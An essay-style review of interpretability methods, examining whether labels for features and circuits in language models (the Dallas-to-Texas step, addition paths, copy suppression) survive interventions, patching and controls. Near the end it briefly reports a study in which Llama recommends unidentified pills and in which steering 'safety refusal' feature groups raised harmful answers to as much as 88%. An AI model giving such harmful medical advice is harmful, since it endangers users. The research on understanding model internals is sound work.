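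## Whether interventions test the label or only show that the component matters

Several labels in ordinary words may fit the same result, even though nobody can retrain such a label to fit it. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. She suppresses a group of features that she has labelled "Texas", and the answer "Austin" becomes less likely. This shows that the group matters, but she would have expected the same drop if she had labelled the group "Austin", "the Dallas area" or "a US state", or if the group did something routine that every question about capitals requires.

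The three views differ on the value of such an experiment. If moving between part and whole improves understanding, an unexpected result should lead the researcher to reconsider her labels. On the hypothesis-testing view, the experiment counts only if its result could have contradicted the label. Someone who thinks the process can confirm almost any first guess will object that many other labels fit the same result. To settle the matter, researchers need a discriminating test, in which two rival labels imply different results.

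### How constrained patching works

Ameisen and colleagues test their explanations by a method they call constrained patching. It deals with a complication of cross-layer features, which write to the MLP outputs of many layers. Changing such a feature at one layer affects only part of what it does. Adding its direction at every layer while the model runs risks counting its effect more than once. The team therefore proceeds in three steps:

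1. Choose a feature or supernode and multiply its activation by a factor *M*.
2. Choose a range of layers. Within it, replace the feature's old contribution to each MLP output with the new one, and hold the rest of those outputs at their original values.
3. Run the model onwards from the last layer in the range, with the attention weights fixed at their original values.

At each layer in the range, this amounts to

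change in MLP output = (*M* − 1) · activation · the feature's direction at that layer

Setting *M* to 0 would remove the contribution. In the acronym and addition experiments, the team mostly set *M* to −1, which removes the contribution and then subtracts it once more. If the activation is 3, the change is −6 times the direction.

The procedure itself nearly guarantees some results. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applies the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, explains which ones. Within the patched range, effects on other features must agree with the direct effects in the graph, because the method blocks all indirect effects. Beyond that range, a prediction can fail, either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the effect or because a multi-step path in the graph doesn't exist in the model. The paper therefore gives most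 weight to changes in the model's output.

The researcher also has to choose the range of layers. For each supernode in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues ended the range at the layer that gave the largest drop in the answer's logit. A poor choice could hide a real effect. The "Analytics" features, for example, act mainly through groups in layers 13 and beyond, and a range that covers those layers blocks the effect. But choosing the range with the largest drop also makes a group look more important than a typical range would, so the size of the drop is weak evidence. The pattern of effects on other groups is better evidence, because the team chose the range using only the logit.

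The open-source library by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching and direct-effects patching as options. Two researchers who suppress the same features in the same model may therefore get different numbers if they use different patching methods.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs in bulk. They calculated how strongly one feature should influence another, then ablated the first and measured the effect on the second. The calculated and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean they ranked the pairs identically. They also made the same changes in the error-corrected substitute and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. These figures help a researcher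 decide how far to trust the arrows in a graph, but they don't depend on the labels.

### One match and one mismatch in addition

Arithmetic is a good place to test labels because a wrong digit is easy to recognise. Ameisen and colleagues find three paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to complete "calc: 36+59=". One handles the final digits. Its features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature labelled "_6 + _9", which promotes answers ending in 5. The other two handle the size of the numbers with moderate or low precision and supply a rough total. Together, the three paths give 95.

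The labels are unusually well supported as descriptions of when these features are active. The team plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots cover every prompt of this kind, so they would show if a feature labelled "ends in 6" responded to every even number.

The labels are less reliable as descriptions of what the features do. In the test described earlier, reversing the "6" features gave 98, which fits 9 + 9, but reversing the "9" features gave 91 instead of 92.

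The label "ends in 6" doesn't imply either prediction, so these results don't show it passing one test and failing another. The label implies that reversing the features should disturb the last digit and leave the rough size alone. Predicting 98 requires the extra assumption that the model will use the remaining digit twice. The answer 91 counts against that assumption, and a researcher could reasonably keep both labels.

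The match is also weaker than it looks. If each reversal produced one of the nine wrong final digits at random, the chance of at least one match in two attempts would be

1 − (8/9)² ≈ 21%

Because the team reported both results, readers can make this calculation. With only the 98, they would probably have been too impressed.

The more modest prediction did better. Both answers stayed in the nineties while the last digit changed. Suppressing the final-digit features of either number weakened the whole final-digit path and left the path for size mostly intact. Suppressing the low-precision features had the opposite effect. When the team reversed "_6 + _9", the answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if the rougher paths were left to determine the result. These tests would have revealed a feature placed on the wrong path. They are good evidence for the division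 into paths, but weaker evidence for exactly what each feature contributes to its path.

### Putting California in place of Texas

The Dallas example is the clearest test of a label's content. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues asked whether it first identifies Texas and then finds its capital, or has memorised the completion. They conclude that it takes both steps but also uses a shortcut.

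The feature groups in the graph from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* are broad. The "capital" group contains four features most active on that exact word, along with others that respond to the idea of a capital in several languages. The team chose its labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so it could not have adjusted them to suit the results.

It first suppressed one group at a time:

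| Group suppressed | What fell | What hardly changed | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas", "say Austin" | "say a capital" | other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital", "say Austin" | "Texas" | |

Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that weren't capitals. This pattern is much more informative than a drop in "Austin" alone. If the "Dallas" group were simply needed for factual questions, suppressing it shouldn't have left the model naming state capitals. But somebody could rename the "Texas" group "Austin" or "the Dallas area" and still predict everything in the table.

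The team then changed the prompt to ask about Oakland, repeated the analysis, and found a "California" group in the corresponding place. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues' result in Gemma-2, described earlier, came from a similar swap.

Substitution tests the labels better than suppression does because the labels then predict a particular word. A drop in "Austin" could have many causes, including general damage to the model. As a rough illustration, suppose that such damage would make the model name one of the other 49 state capitals at random. It would then say "Sacramento" once in 49 attempts, whereas the labels "Texas" and "California" predict that answer nearly every time. Seeing "Sacramento" would therefore favour the labels over general damage by almost 49 to 1. The ratio for a drop in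 "Austin" would be roughly 1 to 1, because both explanations predict it.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses the term "patching ablation" for replacing a component's activity with its activity on an input that has a different answer. It distinguishes this from zero and mean ablation, though it treats all three as counterfactuals. The advantage of patching ablation for testing a label is that the replacement activity has its own meaning, which the researcher can use to make a prediction.

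The 49-to-1 figure applies only to the damage hypothesis. More specific rival hypotheses do better, as this comparison shows. The last column describes a hypothetical experiment in which the researcher makes the same swap but asks for the state's largest city.

| What the two groups represent | Suppress the first group | Swap, ask for the capital | Swap, ask for the largest city |
|---|---|---|---|
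| Texas and California | "Austin" less likely | Sacramento | Los Angeles |
| The answers, Austin and Sacramento | "Austin" less likely | Sacramento | Sacramento, if anything changes |
| The cities, Dallas and Oakland | "Austin" less likely | Sacramento | Los Angeles |
| In both cases, "a US state" | "Austin" less likely | Austin | Houston |

The swap rules out "a US state", because exchanging one general signal for another shouldn't change the answer, but it doesn't rule out the other two labels. The "answers" label is a serious possibility because the new features come from a prompt that the model completes with "Sacramento", so they might already carry that answer. The graph has a separate group for saying "Sacramento", which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, as the largest-city question would. To distinguish a state label from a city label, the researcher could check whether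 the "Texas" group is active on "Fact: the capital of Texas is", which doesn't mention a city.

A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *Input swap graphs* describes a method that swaps a component's input between every pair of prompts and measures how much the output changes. If the output stays the same, the component may encode the same value for both prompts, or it may encode different values that later layers treat alike. For example, replacing Dallas with Houston should leave the answer as "Austin" whether a component encodes the state or the city. The method takes an unchanged output to mean that the values are the same, which seems reliable when a component can encode only a few distinct values.

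The strength of an intervention also affects how well it tests a label. Lindsey and colleagues made other swaps and found that some, in which the new features didn't represent a US state, required a larger injection. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit. If so, the difference supports a label that is specific to states. But a researcher who raises the strength until the answer changes makes the label harder to refute. If she fixed the strength in advance, a failed swap would be evidence about how general the label should be.

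Researchers can also test a label by checking where in the text an intervention works. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were already active on the line break before the second line. If these features represent a planned rhyme, changing them at the line break should affect the second line's last word, but if they only promote the next token, changing them just before the last word should matter more. Researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one position at a time. The intervention had an effect only at the line break, which supports the label "planned word" over "say 'rabbit' now".

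The Dallas case shows that a label can pass a demanding test, but we can't use it to estimate how many labels would. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present come from the successes.

### When causes and effects suggest different labels

"Texas" is a convenient label because it seems to describe both what activates the group and what the group does. For many features, these two descriptions differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two automated labels for each of 100 Gemma-2 features, one based on the texts that activate the feature and the other on the tokens it promotes. They considered labels that had passed their input and output tests.

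| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature's input label was "political events and milestones", while its output label was about units of time, such as days and weeks. Someone who amplified this feature and got text about weekends might reject the input label, even though it could accurately predict when the feature is active.

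The team's output test is also easier than one that compares closely related labels. Two of the judge model's three options come from amplifying random features, so it would be right a third of the time by guessing. Because those two options are unrelated to the feature being labelled, "Texas" and "the American South" should both pass as labels for the same feature.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two roles separately, with an input score and an output score. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the highest-ranked token on the list.

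They tested 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, or 6,800 in total. Most scored high on one measure and near zero on the other, though a few scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third high output scores. Features in the layers between scored low on both, so neither score helps much with the abstract features found there, which are the hardest to label.

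One of their examples shows how easily we can misread an intervention. An early feature responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately doesn't produce the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared. The label "the current word is 'primary'" explains this result well, because "school" often follows "primary". A researcher who expected "primary" in the output would mistakenly conclude that the label was wrong. Whether an intervention counts against a label therefore depends on whether the label describes the feature as detecting a word or producing it. By contrast, amplifying a later feature for "hair", with an output score of 0.81, produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

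Choosing features by their output scores also improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the team reports a two- to threefold improvement over the published results for sparse autoencoders, though its own results without this selection are a fairer comparison.

| Layer of Gemma-2 9B | Published score | Team's score without filtering | With the strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
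| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

Filtering raised the score to about 1.9 times its own unfiltered baseline in layer 20, but only 1.2 times in layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores may be higher than the published ones because of different sampled instructions or an unstable judge model. The distinction between input and output features still seems sound, since it also appears in their other experiments. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it.

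A label should therefore contain two separate claims, such as "active on the word 'primary'" and "promotes words that follow 'primary'". An intervention tests the second claim, and if that claim fails, the researcher may need to change only that half of the label.

### An earlier warning about patching

A substitution can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues describe how this can happen when researchers patch a subspace, replacing only the part of a component's activity that lies along certain directions. Their paper uses prompts such as "The Colosseum is in".

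Suppose a component's activity consists of two numbers. The first records a landmark's location, but no later layer uses it. The second is always zero in normal use, though later layers would respond if it changed. The activity is (−1, 0) for the Colosseum and (1, 0) for a landmark in another country. A researcher takes the Colosseum's activity and patches in the other landmark's value along the diagonal, the direction that weights both numbers equally. This changes the activity from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Later layers respond to the second number, so the model's answer may change to the other country. The researcher then wrongly concludes that the model reads the location from this diagonal.

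In a reply the following year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that good explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how his team trained and evaluated its patches.

The problem is most serious when researchers search for a direction that makes the swap succeed. Lindsey and colleagues took their "California" features from a transcoder that wasn't trained for that purpose, so their swap is less open to this objection. They still chose which features to inject and how strongly, and a strong injection can push a model into states it doesn't normally reach.

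### A test that could overturn a label

To test the "Texas" label, a researcher could combine the Dallas swap with the largest-city question:

1. She writes down a rival that fits the existing evidence, such as "the answer is Austin", and checks that the two labels predict different words. Here they predict "Los Angeles" and "Sacramento".
2. She confirms that the unmodified model answers "Houston" when asked about Dallas and "Los Angeles" when asked about Oakland. If it doesn't know these facts, the test is useless.
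3. She fixes the features, the strength, the range of layers and the type of patching in advance. She can tune them on the capital question, but not on this one.
4. She adds a question whose answer should stay the same, such as which country Dallas is in, and repeats the swap with random features of similar strength. These controls help her recognise general damage.
5. She runs the test on several pairs of states and decides beforehand how many failures would make her give up the label.

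If the model still answers with capitals when the researcher asks for the largest city, and the controls work as expected, she should replace the label "Texas" with one about the answer. If the model names the largest cities, the label about the answer is wrong, but "the Dallas area" is still possible and needs the separate test on a prompt that names Texas directly.

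## Whether different interpreters and methods reach the same reading

Researchers can't run such a test on every label. An easier check is whether another person or method reaches the same interpretation. How much their agreement proves depends on what the two had in common.

Suppose a feature has two plausible labels, and each of two interpreters picks the right one 80% of the time. If they work independently, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If for some features both follow the same published example, which is also right 80% of the time, they always agree on those features but are right only 80% of the time.

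| Share of features on which both follow the example | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% |
| Half | 84% | 86% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Interpreters who share a source agree more often, and their agreement is worth less.

### Groups made by people and by a language model

The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, in place of a human annotator. The model first describes each feature separately, using five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features, and merges, renames or drops groups. The pipeline never gives the model the graph's edges, so the model can't label a feature by its neighbours. This removes one way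 for a circuit explanation to influence the labels it depends on.

The team compared the resulting groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated for Hanna and colleagues' open-source library. A judge model read a description of a group and took two tests. In one, it had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten passages activate the group's features.

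| Who made the groups | Features per group | Correct on features | Correct on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Language model, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | 10% | 50% |

Both people and the language model did far better than random grouping. The model's lead on the feature test may be partly an artefact, because the wrong options come from features that the annotator left ungrouped. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so some of the features they left out may fit their groups well. On passages, people and the model scored almost the same, and the human groups scored slightly higher when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge (72.0% against 70.9%).

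These scores measure whether each grouping is coherent, not whether human annotators and the model group the same features together. Side-by-side diagrams show some differences. For a prompt about the season after spring, the model made a group called "say summer", while the annotators used a general seasons group. For "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", the model separated countries, nationalities and languages, which the annotators had merged into broader groups. Both versions may be reasonable, but they would lead to different descriptions of the circuit.

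A coherent grouping can also miss the mechanism. The team ran the pipeline on about 200 addition prompts, where earlier work had found separate paths for the final digit and the rough size of the sum. A language model then classified the names of the 1,885 groups, and only 12 described an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to digits or symbols in the prompt. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the passage test.

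### The intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions

For *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the researchers wrote 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries, and checked whether the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country. It did for 97. They looked through the other three graphs by hand and found the missing features in two.

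However, the labelling model had a lot of information about what it was supposed to find. It received the original question when describing each feature, although its instructions said to use the question only to resolve ambiguities. When grouping features, it received the question again, along with the three most likely answers. The instructions gave "say California" as an example of a good label and told the model to keep groups for intermediate reasoning steps. The question "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is enough to identify the state as Texas, so the 97 successes are not 97 independent discoveries.

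Two failures, however, suggest that the labels depend on the features as well as the question. When the team applied the same procedure to neurons instead of transcoder features, it produced no "Vermont" group for the question about Burlington, even though Vermont was just as easy to guess from the question. Similarly, GPT-5 mini rarely reported carrying in the addition graphs, though it can presumably carry a one.

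The team also suppressed the intermediate groups, which made the correct answer less likely, and doubled their activity, which made it more likely. As with suppressing "Texas" in the Dallas experiment, this shows that the groups affect the answer but doesn't show whether their labels are correct.

A more direct check would be to give the labelling model the features from the Dallas graph with the wrong question, the one about Oakland, and the answer "Sacramento". If it found a "Texas" group, the label would have come from the features, whereas a "California" group would show that it came from the question. The 100 questions also all had an obvious intermediate step, so we can't estimate from the result how often the pipeline would report a step that the network doesn't use.

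### Grouping features before naming them

One way to reduce the influence of labels is to form the groups before anyone writes a label. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do this by measuring what each feature does on a set of prompts. They call the result an attribution profile. For each prompt, it contains two lists of numbers:

- **Input attribution:** how much each token in the prompt contributes to the feature's activation.
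- **Output contribution:** how much the feature contributes to the logit of each likely answer.

They estimate both from gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. To compare two features, they calculate the similarity *a* of their input lists and the similarity *b* of their output lists, counting negative values as zero. They combine these as

similarity of two features = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

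and average the result over the prompts on which both features appear. This formula, the harmonic mean, is high only when both similarities are high. If two features respond to the same tokens (*a* = 0.9) but have very different effects (*b* = 0.1), their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. A clustering algorithm then divides the features into groups.

Researchers can carry out these steps without a theory of the circuit, so the resulting groups are better evidence than groups assembled to illustrate an explanation. The researchers still chose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition.

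This choice affects which explanation the groups suggest. In an earlier human analysis of the Dallas question, "Dallas" and "Texas" were separate groups, as the two-step explanation requires. The algorithm produced one group, labelled "Dallas Texas", though it might have separated the two if it had produced more groups. Both analyses found that these features matter, but only the human one drew the boundary that would show the model moving from the city to the state.

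Interventions give more support for the two steps. The model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Silencing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Silencing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer. The pattern resembles the one found by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a different model and different components. This agreement is harder to attribute to a quirk of one method, but both teams knew the proposed circuit in advance.

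For addition, the algorithm's groups look more informative than those GPT-5 mini made from descriptions. One group, labeled "sums near 42", is active mainly when the sum is about 40 or 140. Another, labeled "correct even operand sums", responds when the sum is even. But silencing or doubling any single group never changed the model's top answer to 18 + 24, so these tests don't show which groups that answer depends on. The two studies also examined different models, which may add in different ways.

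In a separate comparison, Arora and colleagues had an expert and a language model describe eight groups that people had chosen for the Dallas question, giving both the same information. They scored the descriptions by simulation, as in the automated labelling described earlier, but used attribution profiles instead of activations.

| Group | Inputs, person | Inputs, machine | Outputs, person | Outputs, machine |
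|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| "say Austin" | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| "state" | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The machine's and the expert's input descriptions have almost identical average scores, but that doesn't mean they agree. The machine's description scored much higher than the expert's for "Dallas" and much lower for "say Austin", and even two descriptions with the same score could differ in meaning. The machine's output descriptions scored clearly higher on average, but the team generated 20 of them for each group and kept the one with the highest score, while the expert's descriptions went through no such selection.

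The final labels are less stable than the groups. A last step condenses the descriptions of each group into a name of one to three words, and the appendix lists two sets of names for what appear to be the same groups. Group 44's names differ only in word order ("Dallas Texas" and "Texas Dallas"), but group 0 is called both "western state capitals" and "Montana capitals", and group 39 is called both "small state names" and "Delaware Wyoming". The paper doesn't explain the difference. A reader who saw only one list would not know how much the wording might have varied.

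### A matched control for labelled groups

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules to assign each feature a role based on how it responds to a few extra probe prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". If a feature's activity peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, for example, the rules label it a detector for that word.

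The extra prompts can correct a misleading first impression. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is active on "is", which might suggest that it detects the verb. On the extra prompts, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)". The rules still depend on human choices. The researchers adjusted the thresholds on a small set of circuits before fixing them, and based the possible roles on published case studies.

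Birardi and Paulo test the groups by swapping one answer for another, as in the experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California". As a control, they make the same kind of change to random sets of features. Each random set has as many features as the labelled group, spread over the same layers, but drawn from outside all the groups related to the question. If the labelled groups worked only because many features were changed at once, the random sets should work about as well.

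| Question | Number of swaps | Success with labelled groups | Success with matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The difference is large enough to rule out general disruption as the main explanation, at least for capitals and books. Another control, using features with as much total influence on the answer as the labelled ones, succeeded in only 4.2% of the swaps between capitals.

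The success rates are generous because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. They also counted a swap as a success if the first piece of the new answer appeared anywhere in the model's continuation. With all the groups and one fixed strength, only about 31% of the swaps between capitals succeeded. The researchers also searched for the right strength for the random sets, so this doesn't explain why those sets did so much worse.

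The control can't confirm the exact labels, because it uses random features rather than a rival interpretation. In one failed swap, the researchers suppressed the "company" features for Windows and amplified those for Oculus, but the model tended to continue with "Rift", an Oculus product, rather than the founder's name. They suggest that the groups labelled as companies represent products instead.

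The pipeline's feature groups could be compared with human ones only for the Dallas question. The test tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to Austin, using either the pipeline's or the human annotators' groups for Texas. The pipeline's groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38, while random features never did. Both versions of the test used the pipeline's groups for the other 49 states, so the two methods were not fully independent. The pipeline put 458 features into eight groups, whereas the annotators put 21 into five. The similar success rates therefore suggest that both selections include enough of the relevant features, but not that they divide the network in the same way.

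### Changing the parts themselves

All these comparisons take the features as given. If another decomposition of the same network produced different features, interpreters could agree on every label and still disagree with people who used the other decomposition.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and text learn the same features when only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, is changed. In one part of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of them across seeds. Features also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models, though some autoencoder designs were more stable than others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete list of what the network really uses.

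A feature in one autoencoder that has no match in another isn't necessarily false, since one might have a single feature for "digital" where the other has separate features for the capitalized and lowercase word. But a researcher who used only one of these autoencoders might think that the network itself represents the word that way.

Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in a position paper the same year that researchers should prioritize consistency and can improve it by choosing a suitable design. They reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs on language-model activity. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because it averages how similar the matched features are, while Paulo and Belrose counted how many were similar enough to count as the same. Better consistency would make circuit explanations easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't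 show that they are right, since a design could lead to the same mistake on every run.

Results can also differ by the kind of component. On the questions about capitals, GPT-5 mini placed 60.2% of the transcoder features in groups but 21.6% of the neurons. Neurons may be harder to interpret, or the pipeline may suit transcoder features better because it was developed on them.

A more revealing comparison involves a circuit that researchers had already studied in detail. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues examined how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that suppress years before the first date and promote years after it. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a second study of the same task using cross-layer transcoders.

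The two analyses are broadly similar, since both found components that favour later years. But the neurons in the original study adjust to the date in the prompt, while some of the most influential transcoder features hardly do. One of them favours years above 60 whatever the first date is, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other features respond only to one date or a narrow range of dates. Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, another for multiples of five, and one that favours small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

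The label "greater-than feature" therefore deserves some caution. A feature that favours large numbers regardless of the first date will often help the model choose a later year, but it doesn't compare anything. "Promotes large numbers" describes this effect more accurately than "greater-than", which describes the task. However, the feature's top passages suggest that it responds to the later years in a series. Goodfire points out this conflict but doesn't explain it.

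This replication was only partly independent. The researchers knew the earlier result, copied its method of analysis, and hand-picked features with clear or interesting interpretations. But they also reported features that didn't fit the published explanation, so it did not determine what they found. They selected the features on a single prompt and suggest that averaging over several prompts might give a cleaner circuit, closer to the original. That would be worth trying, but a better match would be weak evidence if researchers kept changing the selection method until they got one.

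### Shared text and shared examples

The simplest way for interpreters to share a mistake is to learn it from the same text. "Dallas" and "Texas" often appear together, so two autoencoders trained on similar text might each learn one feature for both, even if the network distinguishes them. Two language models might then label this feature "Texas", because both have learned that Dallas is in Texas. All four systems would agree, but their agreement would reflect how people write about Dallas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* used judge models from different companies, which protects against the quirks of one model but not against knowledge they all share.

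Published examples are a more specific problem. The method of Arora and colleagues forms groups without labels, but the instructions for naming them contain one worked example, in which a group that responds to Dallas and promotes Texas receives the label "Texas". Birardi and Paulo developed their rules on questions about state capitals. Both then tested their methods on this kind of question, and so did the team that used GPT-5 mini. The agreement between them is good evidence that several methods can recover a familiar circuit. It is much weaker evidence about circuits for which nobody has a model answer. (A language model may also remember published circuits from its training, which is a separate problem.)

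Familiar examples can influence the search for unfamiliar circuits. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, and another language model rated how interesting they were. The rating instructions illustrated the criteria with published cases, including the hidden "Texas" step. The researchers reviewed the ten selected graphs and considered two interesting. One came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model completes with "Fork". Several groups in the graph had labels related to rivers, though the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This supports the river labels because the continuation wasn't part of the evidence used to choose them. But a search like this is more likely to find new examples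 of known patterns than a kind of mechanism that nobody has described.

Arora and colleagues also tried their method on a less familiar behaviour, in which Llama sometimes responds to a prompt by recommending unidentified pills. Without any intervention, 28% of its answers were harmful. Silencing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as expected from its label. But doubling "safety refusal trigger", which should presumably have made the model more cautious, raised the share of harmful answers to 66%. Silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made harmful answers rarer, but it doubled their share to 56%. Giving medical advice is also more complicated than naming a capital, so the lack of a published example may not be the reason these two labels failed.

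## Whether mistaken labels have been found and corrected

The label "safety refusal trigger" failed when Arora and colleagues tested it. Correcting a label also requires finding a better one and rewriting the explanation that used the old one. Such corrections would be rare if going back and forth between labels and circuits only reinforced first guesses. Researchers have re-examined at least four well-known labels closely enough to show what changed and why.

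| Network | First label | Later label | Source of the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | "negative name mover" | suppresses copying in general | ordinary web text, outside the task |
| A network trained on Othello moves | "black" or "white" | "mine" or "theirs" | the same network and game |
| Networks that combine permutations | multiplies matrices | checks cosets, then a combination of the two | the same task |
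| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "planned rhyme" | unchanged, but now two separate claims | mostly the same task, in other models |

### A head that worked against the right answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In their account, the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. They assigned 26 attention heads to these steps and to some supporting roles. The heads for the last step attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so they labelled these heads "name movers".

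The team found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's direct contribution with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how this changed the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". The gap shrank for three heads, which means they normally push the output towards the right answer. It grew for two others, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), which means they normally push the output away from it.

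The team calculated the effect of these two heads when they attend fully to a given name. In 98% of cases, that name was among the five tokens they suppressed most, compared with 12% for an average head. The team labelled them "negative name movers" and speculated that they help the model "hedge", which would reduce its training loss when it makes mistakes.

This label fitted all the evidence from the task. But the correct answer is always a name, and the team tested the heads only on names, so neither the task nor the tests could have shown that names were irrelevant.

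Researchers studying other narrow tasks had also found heads that favoured the wrong answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained these findings together by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. In the paper's example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because the word has just appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The new label, "copy suppression", applies to any token the model is about to repeat.

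The head's weights support the broader label. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that same token among the ten that the head suppresses most. To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, the team removed everything else it does. They kept only the part of its output that pushes down the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then calculated

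share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head's whole direct effect removed)

They measured each change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. On ordinary web text, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect.

That figure depends on the measure. When the team used the absolute change in the model's prediction error, the share was 45%. The same procedure gave more than 50% for many other heads, though none scored as high as 10.7. In a stricter test, where the head's attention could depend only on which tokens the model was predicting, copy suppression explained 25%, or 61% after the team allowed for related words and fitted some corrections. The label "copy suppression" is therefore incomplete, but it covers far more text than "negative name mover".

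The new label also changed the circuit explanation. A head that suppresses names could work independently of the name movers, but a head that suppresses predictions needs another component to make the prediction first, which in this task is the name movers' role. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to the two negative heads. Measuring the name movers' importance by ablation alone would therefore have underestimated it.

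In Chang's terms, this was mostly enrichment, because the old label was right about the task but too narrow to cover what the head does elsewhere. The guess about hedging may also have been partly right. Removing the head's direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, though the team warns that this could be incidental. Arthur Conmy worked on both papers, so he helped to make the first guess and later to revise it.

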